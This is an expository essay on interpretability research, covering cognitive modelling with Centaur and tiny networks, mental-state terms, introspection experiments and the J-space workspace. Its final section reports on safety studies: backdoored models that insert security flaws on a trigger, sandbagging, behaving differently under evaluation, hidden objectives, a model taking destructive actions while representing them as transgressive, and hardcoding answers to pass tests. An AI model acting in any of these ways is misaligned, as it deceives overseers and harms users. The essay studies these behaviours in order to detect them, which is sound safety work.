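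Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The best evidence for this is how it performs when given only the choices. If someone has pressed the same key five times in a row, a sixth press may be likely whatever the task is. A network can therefore beat a cognitive model without understanding the task.

The other two conditions show less. Even without instructions, a model can infer much of the task from a record that a participant rejected a tree and would have earned 50 points by planting it. The order to choose J is also an odd test for a system trained to predict people. If the transcript shows a participant pressing other keys, the best prediction is that the participant will keep ignoring the order.

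*From Prediction to Understanding* describes reliance on patterns in choice sequences as incompatible with human decision-making. That goes too far, because people have habits, and a complete theory of their choices should include them. The problem is that Centaur's score doesn't separate the part due to habit from the part due to reasoning about the task.

### Using Centaur to correct a theory

Even a predictor that nobody understands can show where a theory goes wrong. When a theory fails to predict a choice, the choice may have been random, or the theory may be missing something. If Centaur predicted the same choice well, it wasn't random. Researchers can find such choices with scientific regret minimization, a method that Mayank Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2020. Training the predictor usually requires a large dataset from the task being studied, but Centaur has already been trained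 on data from many tasks.

Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts of differing reliability had rated each product as good (1) or bad (0). The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

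Suppose the most reliable expert likes only product A, and the second and third experts like only product B. The table lists the ratings from the most to the least reliable expert.

| Rule | Weights for the four experts | A (1, 0, 0, 0) | B (0, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Count positive ratings | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Follow the best expert | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Mixture, 90% best expert | 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125 | 1 | 0.875 |

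The model turns the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ into a probability:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (s_A - s_B)}}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes choices less random. With $\beta = 2$, the rule from DeepSeek-R1 counts the ratings, because there is no tie, and gives A a probability of 12%. Suppose a participant chooses A, and Centaur had given that choice a probability of 60%. The difference in surprisal is $\log(0.60/0.12)$, or about 1.6, so the choice goes on the list for inspection. If Centaur had also given A 12%, the difference would be zero and there would be no reason to revise the rule.

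Binz and colleagues inspected the ten choices with the largest differences. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a mixture of the two strategies, which raises the probability of A in the example to 56%. The mixture also fitted the real data far better than the strict rule. On the Akaike information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, the rule from DeepSeek-R1 scored 181.7 (lower is better), while the mixture, a one-line formula, scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

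They found the pattern and compared the models using the same participants, so new participants would provide a fairer test. Their conclusion that people combine two simple strategies instead of computing a weighted sum of the ratings is also open to doubt, because the mixture is itself a weighted sum, as its row of weights shows. The weighted sum it outperformed had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and one with adjustable weights could make exactly the same predictions as the mixture. Centaur helped to find the right weights, but choices alone cannot show whether people use two strategies or one. Recording which ratings people look at, and in what order, might help to settle this, and Orr and colleagues criticise the Centaur study for leaving out such data.

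### Networks small enough to plot

Another solution is to make the predictor itself simple enough to understand. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks with just one to four units, each on the choices of a single animal or person. Like Elman's networks, these carry their activations forward between steps. After every trial, the network receives the last choice and its outcome, updates its units and gives the probability that each option will be chosen next.

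In one experiment, two monkeys chose repeatedly between two options. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, until these probabilities switched without warning. A two-unit network predicted the monkeys' choices better than any of the classical models tested. The researchers compared the networks with more than 30 such models across three animal tasks, and larger networks did no better than the tiny ones.

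The plots that explain a one-unit network use the log odds of choosing the first option:

$$L = \log \frac{P(A_1)}{P(A_2)}$$

An $L$ of 2 means an 88% chance of choosing $A_1$, and an $L$ of 0 means indifference. For each possible outcome, Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in $L$ against its current value.

Suppose a monkey prefers $A_1$, but choosing $A_1$ repeatedly brings no reward. Under simple reward learning, the monkey gradually loses its preference and becomes indifferent, so the curve for this outcome reaches zero change at $L = 0$. Under Bayesian inference, the failure of $A_1$ is evidence that $A_2$ is now the better option, so the monkey comes to prefer $A_2$, and the curve reaches zero change only at a strongly negative $L$. The network fitted to one monkey followed the reward-learning pattern. Its curves also bent in a way that implied the learning rate depended on the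 monkey's current preference. None of the classical models included this dependence.

In standard models with forgetting, the value of an unrewarded option decays towards zero. In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, it moved towards the value of the other option. If the chosen option had a value of 0.2 and the other 0.6, a failure would *raise* the value of the chosen one. When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a classical model, the model predicted choices nearly as well as the network. They revised the theory much as in the product experiment, except that they could read the missing rule from the network's dynamics instead of guessing it from a list of errors.

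The networks required 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform classical models, but people in the human experiments completed only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network on data from all the participants, then trained a tiny network for each person to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For one mouse, this method reduced the trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

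Human choices were also more complicated. Networks with two to four units still beat classical models with the same number of changing variables, but the best networks had 5 to 20 units, too many to plot directly. The researchers summarised the dynamics of these larger networks with linear regressions, which are easier to read but can miss the bends and fixed points that made the one-unit plots informative.

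Da Pelo and colleagues' objection applies even to a network that researchers understand completely. A two-unit network may give an exact account of how a monkey's preferences change, but it doesn't show that the monkey's brain stores two values. The account is a precise hypothesis about the algorithm that brain recordings could test.

### Automating the search for a theory

DeepSeek-R1's suggestion about the product ratings was a small step towards automating the discovery of theories. People still chose the promising explanation from several, turned it into equations and corrected it. In a more automated version, a language model would write many candidate theories as short programs, fit each to the data, and revise the ones that predict best. In 2025, Milena Rmus and colleagues proposed using language models to generate cognitive models.

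A program found this way has an advantage over both kinds of network because its steps are explicit from the start. It may still be hard to understand if the search keeps adding exceptions to improve the fit. A search through thousands of programs will also find some that fit by luck, so the best-fitting program needs testing on participants whose data were not used in the search. The search is also limited to ideas that the language model proposes, whereas a tiny network can reveal a rule that nobody has put into words.

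| Approach | Strength in prediction | What researchers can read |
|---|---|---|
| Classical model | Needs little data, but often misses real patterns | Every term |
| Centaur | Covers many tasks, including some new ones | Its predictions, but not yet its mechanism |
| Network with one or two units | Better than classical models, but only for the task it learned | The full dynamics, from a plot |
| Network with 5 to 20 units | Best of the tiny networks on human data | A simplified summary |
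| Program found by search | Depends on the candidates and the data | Every step, if the program stays short |

The scores of Centaur and the tiny networks do not show which predicts better, because the two studies used different data and different classical models. In an experiment with few participants, researchers could train a tiny network on Centaur's predictions, which would give them dynamics they can plot. But the tiny network would also learn any shortcut that Centaur takes, so researchers would need to find situations where the tiny network and the classical theory predict different choices, and then run those trials with people.

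## Applying words for mental states to model internals

If Centaur turned out to store a value for each option in a gambling task, researchers would probably write that it expects one option to pay more. For a person, expecting a reward involves more than storing a number, such as being surprised when the reward doesn't come. Interpretability papers also describe models as planning, believing, understanding and introspecting. To judge such a description, a reader can ask what the word requires, what finding inside the model would meet that requirement, and whether a simpler description fits the evidence equally well.

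Someone who plans represents a future outcome and lets it guide earlier steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night", and the model added "Prepared to face the coming fight". The model already represented "fight" at the start of its line. When the researchers replaced this representation with one of "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

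The change also affected the word before the rhyme, which doesn't fit the simpler description that the model picks a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. "Plan" is therefore a reasonable word here, in a modest sense. "Deliberate" and "want" would need further evidence, because nothing in the experiment shows that the model weighed several endings or wanted to write a good poem.

### What a representation is about

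Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that questions about such words affect how researchers work. One of their examples is the word "feature", which can mean a direction inside a model or the property that the direction represents. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. Whether a model represents its user's age is a question about content, and whether it does so with one neuron or many is a separate question about vehicles.

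Researchers also need a view of what determines a vehicle's content. If content depends on what activates a neuron, Cammarata's neuron for cats and cars represents V shapes. If it depends on how later parts of the network use the neuron, the neuron may represent cats and cars. To find out what the neuron represents, researchers would test it with more pictures on the first view and change its activity on the second.

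Williams and colleagues also question the search for a single true set of features. A network may have several useful descriptions, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. Researchers often treat it as a defect when a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several, but both sets of features may be useful, which is a good reason to choose the autoencoder's size to suit the purpose.

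### Three tiers of understanding

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections". It distinguishes three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. The main evidence that a language model does this is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, which an association between English words would not explain. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge, so it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers amplified the feature, the chatbot kept bringing up the bridge, which shows that the feature affects the output but not that the model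 uses it sensibly. Better evidence would be an internal change that altered several of the model's inferences at once, such as those about the bridge's city, colour and age.

State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeping track of those facts as they change. Feng and Steinhardt's label swaps provide some evidence for it, because a memorised string of words would not explain how the model responded to them. However, the study of the seven boxes suggests that a model retrieves facts when they are needed rather than maintaining a representation of the world.

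Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples but fails on new ones until, after much more training, it suddenly succeeds. Measures of the network's complexity rise during memorisation and often fall just as it begins to generalise, which suggests that the network has replaced a list of cases with something shorter. Li and Webb's small networks similarly moved from word statistics to an abstract rule after long training. But Llama models can get arithmetic right using heuristics, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee principled understanding.

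The tiers are useful because they divide the vague question of whether a model understands into several that experiments can address. They also set a lower standard for understanding than the everyday use of the word does. Beckmann and Queloz consider understanding in models radically different from human understanding, partly because models run several mechanisms for a task in parallel. For example, models use a mixture of mechanisms to find an item in a list.

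### Attitudes to propositions

People usually explain one another's behavior by what they believe and want. In "Ann believes that the shop is open", the proposition is that the shop is open, and belief is Ann's attitude to it. She could also hope or doubt that it is open. In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed interpreting AI systems in the same way, which he called "propositional interpretability". An ideal tool would keep a running log of a system's attitudes, such as what it believes, what it is trying to achieve and how probable it considers various claims.

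Most current methods fall short of this because they find concepts rather than propositions. A method that detects "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show whether the model represents that spiders have eight legs or is merely processing a text that mentions all three. Feng's decoder comes closer because it produces whole statements, but it does not show the model's attitude toward them. A model could represent the same statement when reading a news report, a novel or a lie.

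To show that a model believes a statement, researchers would have to find a difference between accepting it and merely considering it, and show that changing this difference affects what the model then infers. Tracking what a character in a story believes is a separate ability, since a reader can know that the character is wrong.

### Asking a model about a concept inserted into its activations

Introspection makes further demands. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's report about its own state:

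1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state, so a different state would produce a different report.
3. The influence is internal. A model that works out its state by reading what it has just written does not qualify.
4. The model represents the fact that it is in the state before it reports it.

The last condition excludes a simple case. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to output "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love". The answer is true, but the model may only have started with the usual words, "I am thinking about", and then added the word it was pushed towards.

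To get around this, Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude models whether they noticed anything at all. To get a vector for "dust", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could insert thoughts into its activations, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the vector while the model responded. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

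| Test of Claude Opus 4.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept inserted at the best layer and strength | Noticed and named in about 20% of trials |
| Nothing inserted | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| Random vector inserted, at four times the strength | Noticed in 9 of 100 trials |
| Concept inserted, but the model may talk about any concept if it notices nothing | 18% of 50 trials |
| Concept inserted, with only the question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" | 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness |

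The model usually failed. In one trial with "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Still, its 20% success rate is well above the false alarm rate, which could be at most about 3%, since there were no false alarms in 100 trials.

Two simpler explanations also fail. The vectors did not increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions, so they were not just making the model say yes to anything. The model also did nearly as well when it could talk about dust whether or not it claimed to notice a thought, so it was not making the claim just to get a chance to talk about dust.

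Lindsey acknowledges that a simpler explanation remains possible. The model may have a mechanism that responds when activations are unusual for the context. Once the model has answered "yes", the inserted vector would push it towards the right word, as such vectors normally do. This would satisfy the fourth condition only weakly, because the model would represent that something is odd rather than that it is thinking about dust. Lindsey did not find the representation that the condition requires. He thinks models most likely have several narrow mechanisms for different kinds of self-report rather than a general ability to inspect themselves.

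A follow-up study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model that half the trials are controls and scores noticing a thought separately from naming it. Separate scores matter because a model can notice a thought without naming it correctly. When Lindsey inserted random vectors, the model sometimes noticed them and then named things like "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern.

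Gurnee and colleagues also adapted the test, but in their version the response already contained a claim to have detected a thought, and the model had to supply the word for it. The model named the inserted concept in most trials, though this higher rate measures only naming. When they inserted nothing, the most likely word was "elephant", and the model did represent "elephant" while reading the question. A report can therefore depend on a real internal state and still be wrong about where that state came from.

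### The global workspace in people

Why would a model be able to report some of its internal states and not others? A leading answer to the same question about people is global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. The brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, such as those for recognising faces or keeping balance, and people are mostly unaware of them. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to many of these processes. The person can then talk about it, remember it and reason with it.

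Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of global workspace theory for the brain, in which neurons with long connections broadcast the information. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited, describes two signs of the workspace. One is ignition. A faint image causes brief local activity, but when an image is strong enough to reach awareness, activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself about a quarter of a second after the image appears. The other is limited capacity, which is why people concentrating on one thing can miss a person in a gorilla costume.

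### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude models. They began with reportability and asked which internal states generally dispose a model to say a given word, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations $h_{\ell}$ at position $t$ would affect the final layer at that position and all later ones $t'$. They averaged this over positions and 1,000 texts:

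$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The matrix $W$ turns the model's final vector into word scores. Apart from a rescaling step, $W J_\ell h_\ell$ gives a score for every word, and the highest-scoring words describe what the activations dispose the model to say. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to a single text. The method is called the Jacobian lens because $J_\ell$ is a table of rates of change, which mathematicians call a Jacobian.

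The lens gives every word in the vocabulary a direction in each layer. Activations that combine only a few of these directions make up what the researchers call the J-space. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

The lens often detected words that appeared in neither the input nor the output. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence while the lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven". Telling the model to ignore a topic made the topic show up in the lens more than giving no instruction did, but less than telling the model to think about it. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear have trouble keeping it out of mind.

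### Swapping spiders for ants

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that reportable states affect reports almost by construction. Their more informative experiments changed a concept that the model used but did not output. For example, a model has to identify the animal to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When the researchers swapped the activations' components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

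Swapping the animal worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used the animal to find the answer, and that the animal swap didn't work merely because the direction for "ant" contained some "6".

The researchers also tested how much of this effect depends on the J-space. They found a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

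One experiment used passages without naming their language. While the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
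| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches languages | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern held across eight passages. The model therefore uses one representation of the language for writing and another for answering questions. A general disturbance would not explain why one swap changed the first three answers but not the other two.

### How far the comparison with a workspace goes

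A simpler description of these results is that the model keeps some concepts in a common, word-like format that many later components can use, which is already an important finding. The term "global workspace" also implies broadcasting, limited capacity and competition for entry, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

The evidence for broadcasting is good. Some attention heads specialise in copying J-space directions between positions, and the perceptrons amplify these directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Disabling the top 1% of these heads reduced reports of inserted concepts from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce them.

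The model's capacity is harder to compare with that of human working memory. About 25 word directions are active at once, but many describe the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and colleagues put human working memory at three or four items. They had also asked for evidence of ignition, and Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment that blended the input vectors for two countries. Early layers represented the two countries in proportion to the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other.

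The division between deliberate and automatic processing is less well supported. When the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, the model became much worse at translating, writing sonnets and answering questions with a hidden step. It still did well at classifying sentiment, which seems automatic, but also on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that few people would call automatic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic processing in a model could be defined as processing that does not depend on the J-space. The claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would then be true by definition, and researchers would need another way to predict which tasks depend on the J-space.

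Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the models have subjective experience or reproduce the theory's whole architecture. They found no clearly separate specialised processors, and a transformer has no loops within a single pass through its layers, whereas the brain's workspace relies on loops. They also think the lens shows only part of the workspace, since it covers only concepts with one-token names.

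Whether the findings justify the word "conscious" depends on what consciousness requires. Dehaene and colleagues hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace. They call the discovery a landmark, but advise caution because the model lacks a body, an enduring memory of events and sustained activity of its own. Higher-order theories require a system to represent that it is representing something, and the lens only sometimes shows words such as "thinking" alongside the content. Under theories that tie consciousness to biology, the results are irrelevant. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result demonstrates neither the presence nor the absence of experience.

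Models' descriptions of their own experience don't settle whether they have any. Removing J-space directions made Claude describe its "stream of consciousness" in flatter, more mechanical language, but it had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of a person opening a long-awaited letter. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, which a model could do without having experiences.

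### Why people's reports are no gold standard

Unreliability alone is not a reason to reject models' self-reports, since people's self-reports are unreliable too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about causes, and that an outside observer would offer the same explanations.

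Models do something similar. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that when a model explains how it added two numbers, the explanation has little to do with how it got the result. This is probably because its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the one.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles research on choice blindness, in which researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most people did not notice the switch, and many explained why they preferred that face. Lindsey asked a model to say the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but wrote the answer himself, for example "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had inserted the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often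 said that the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason. Inserting the vector for an unrelated word, or inserting the one for "bread" only after the answer, did not have this effect.

The model's judgement that it meant to say "bread" evidently depended on its earlier activations, which supports self-report, but the model still invented its explanation. People may be similar. Dehaene and colleagues say that human introspection is genuine but mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thought. Someone doing a long sum can report the intermediate results, but not how they recognised the digits. The lens likewise finds intermediate results that a model can report, while the character count it uses to determine when to start a new line stays outside the J-space unless someone asks about it.

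This suggests trusting a model's reports about what it is representing more than its reports about why it did something. Researchers can also adapt Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers as a control, by asking a second model to predict what the first will do or say about itself. If the second does as well as the first, the first model's accuracy doesn't require special access to its own states. Lindsey describes a dispute over this kind of comparison. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same task. Song and colleagues replied that models are good at predicting any model similar to themselves, and found no further advantage when a model predicted itself.

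### Jealousy as a test case

In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) at least begin by defining social-comparison jealousy, following psychological research, as a reaction to someone else's superiority. They concentrate on two causes. The other person must do better, and the skill must matter to how the jealous person sees themselves. A keen pianist may envy a better pianist, but probably not a better swimmer.

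Shou and Guan had another language model write 200 pairs of short scenarios for jealousy and 200 for each of its two causes, superiority and personal relevance. The scenarios in a pair differed only in the relevant factor. Shou and Guan averaged the differences in activations to get a direction for each factor, and removed the overlap between directions. Then they estimated how much each cause contributes to jealousy, and added or subtracted the directions to see how the models' judgements of jealousy changed. As a control, they did the same for whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday. They report that eight models from three families represent jealousy as a linear combination of the two causes, with superiority as the trigger and personal relevance as a multiplier.

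However, a trigger with a multiplier differs from a linear combination. Suppose each cause is either absent or present, and jealousy runs from 0 to 10.

| Other person does better | Skill matters | Causes add | Causes multiply |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 5 | 0 |
| yes | no | 5 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 10 | 10 |

Psychological theory is closer to the last column, since people who are outdone at something they don't care about tend to feel indifferent, or even proud of the other person. Testing whether models match the theory requires a term for the interaction between the two causes, as well as a weight for each.

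The weekday control shows that an arbitrary difference between stories is not enough, but it is easy to pass. A story in which someone fails while a friend succeeds also involves disappointment and perhaps unfairness, so directions for those would be a better comparison.

Even with better controls, the experiment would support only the claim that models represent what makes people jealous. Shou and Guan go further when they write of detecting and suppressing "toxic emotional states". The models judged scenarios about other people, and a reader can recognise jealousy in a character without feeling jealous. To justify calling a model jealous, even in a purely functional sense, researchers would have to put the model itself in a situation such as losing to another model at an assigned task. They could then test whether the same direction becomes active, whether the model helps its rival less,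 and whether removing the direction restores that help.

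## What the same research gives AI safety

Psychologists would want to know whether a model that helped its rival less was jealous in a way that resembles human jealousy. A company about to release that model would mainly want to know whether it will also give customers less help, and how to prevent that. The same experiment could help both, but the company needs an answer about its particular model before that model does any harm.

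Safety researchers hope to use interpretability to detect hidden aims and deception, add to the evidence developers gather before a release, predict how a model will behave in untested situations, and find where to correct a fault. Barez and colleagues explain why behavioural tests leave gaps in all these areas. Test questions leak into training data, so a model may score well because it has memorised the answers. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them (evaluation awareness). And a test that reveals a fault does not show which part of the model caused it.

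### What developers have found inside models

The clearest success so far involves a behaviour that researchers planted. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that a linear probe could detect from the model's activations whether the behaviour had been triggered. Given one triggered and one untriggered case chosen at random, the probe scored the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time. The probe therefore detected a danger that training had failed to remove, although the researchers knew what to look for.

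Companies now use such methods on models they intend to sell and report the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. On Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried sparse autoencoder features; attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output; and activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The company's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them.

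If that is right, it affects the choice of remedy. Better instructions may help a model that doesn't recognise an action as forbidden, but a model that recognises this and acts anyway needs something else. "Aware" may be too strong, though, since a representation of wrongdoing could be active simply because the situation involves a rule. To test whether the representation plays any part in the model's decision, researchers could suppress it and check whether the choice changes.

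Developers have also used models' internals to improve behavioural tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when its input looked like an evaluation, so its good results were hard to trust. Researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested by adding a steering vector, a direction in activation space, to its activations, and then tested it again. They could do this without explaining how the model recognises tests.

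Attempts to correct models' faults have had mixed results. Early methods for editing a single fact in a model's weights damaged its other abilities, though Barez and colleagues report that newer ones do much less harm. Steering vectors can make a model less inclined to flatter, but a vector derived from one set of examples often works poorly on related tasks, and there is no signal when it stops working. Written instructions are simpler and often change a model's behaviour more effectively.

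Prediction has had less attention, but some results are encouraging. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which activations measured before a round of further training predicted how well the model would score on alignment afterwards. In another, researchers could sometimes detect from internal features that a model was becoming misaligned before behavioural tests showed it.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

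Researchers use auditing games to test whether internal methods help an investigator who does not know the answer. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another tries to discover it. In a 2025 game organised by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder game, in which some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Investigators who could only question the models failed to identify which ones were underperforming. Sparse autoencoders and probes showed some promise, but only after the game, when the investigators already knew which models these were. The game exposed weaknesses in the methods, but with ten models and one team of investigators it was too small to measure how often they work.

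In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They gave each version of a Llama model with 70 billion weights one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or flattering the user. Two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It had 16 attempts per model with each set of tools.

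With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings of texts, and the audited model continued them. The table shows the average change in the agent's success rate when it had one of five tools that read or altered activations.

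| How the model acquired the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Change with internal tools |
|---|---|---:|
| Documents describing the behaviour | weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations demonstrating it | weaker | about 0 |
| Documents describing the behaviour | stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations demonstrating it | stronger | −3.8 points |

The internal tools helped most with the easiest models. They could also hurt performance, because an agent that follows a false lead has less time for useful questions. A steering vector meant to make models more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because it produced confessions to faults the models did not have.

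Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, where a model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 when it was also shown features related to regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two tools that only varied the prompts.

Information from inside a model is also useless if the investigator misreads it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for programming competitions, but the investigating agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable agent might narrow it, so the results are evidence about current tools used by a fairly small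 model, not about the value of internal information in principle.

Other studies suggest that information from inside a model should matter most when the model doesn't explain its decisions truthfully. An internal tool may seem to help merely because using it involves asking the model more questions, so *Pando* (2026) gives every method the same record of questions and answers. It then varies whether the models explain their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. When they were false or missing, methods that measure how sensitive the output is to small changes did better than prompting. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of models with planted clinical biases, audits without internal access also succeeded more often on models whose written reasoning stated the bias (the correlation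 was 0.79).

This fits the hope that internal methods will help when a model's own account cannot be trusted. But it is hard to reconcile with the table, where internal methods did worst on the models trained hardest to stay silent. The studies used different internal methods and tasks, so the type of method may explain the difference.

Researchers planted all of these behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a tool that helps find them will also help find behaviours that arise naturally. The narrow training used to plant a behaviour seems to change a small, readable part of a model's representations. Behaviours that develop gradually over ordinary training may be spread more widely and be harder to find.

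### Where the two purposes need different research

Safety researchers have to study the very large models that companies deploy, while psychologists often prefer small ones trained on about as much language as a child encounters. Small models take little compute to train repeatedly, so they are good for developing methods for both fields, but findings about them carry over less reliably to large models. For example, a safety team that studied only GPT-2 would have missed the separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning that Han and colleagues found in larger models. Psychologists can learn from the same result how abilities can be organised, but hardly anything about how a child acquires them.

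The two purposes also treat exceptions differently. Psychologists usually average over many trials to find out what people typically do, whereas a safety researcher may be looking for something a model does once in 10,000 conversations. If $p$ is the probability of the behaviour in one conversation, the probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent tests is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a behaviour, a thousand tests would reveal it only about 10% of the time, and a 95% chance would require roughly 30,000 tests. One of the models in *AuditBench* gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. The agent testing the model usually discovered the behaviour by having it write the user's side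 of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

Research on typical behaviour still helps AI safety, because some monitoring systems record a model's activations during normal use and flag large deviations. Psychologists can also learn from exceptions, as they have from patients with unusual brain damage. But they can learn nothing about people from a preference that researchers planted in a model.

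An alarm can be useful without explaining what it detects. The probe for the code-writing model would be just as useful if nobody knew how the year led to the security flaws. A psychologist would still want that explanation, so even a perfect alarm would be only a starting point for psychology. An alarm does need a very low false positive rate. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, and that a probe catches 99 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. That might be acceptable if a second, more resource-intensive check follows.

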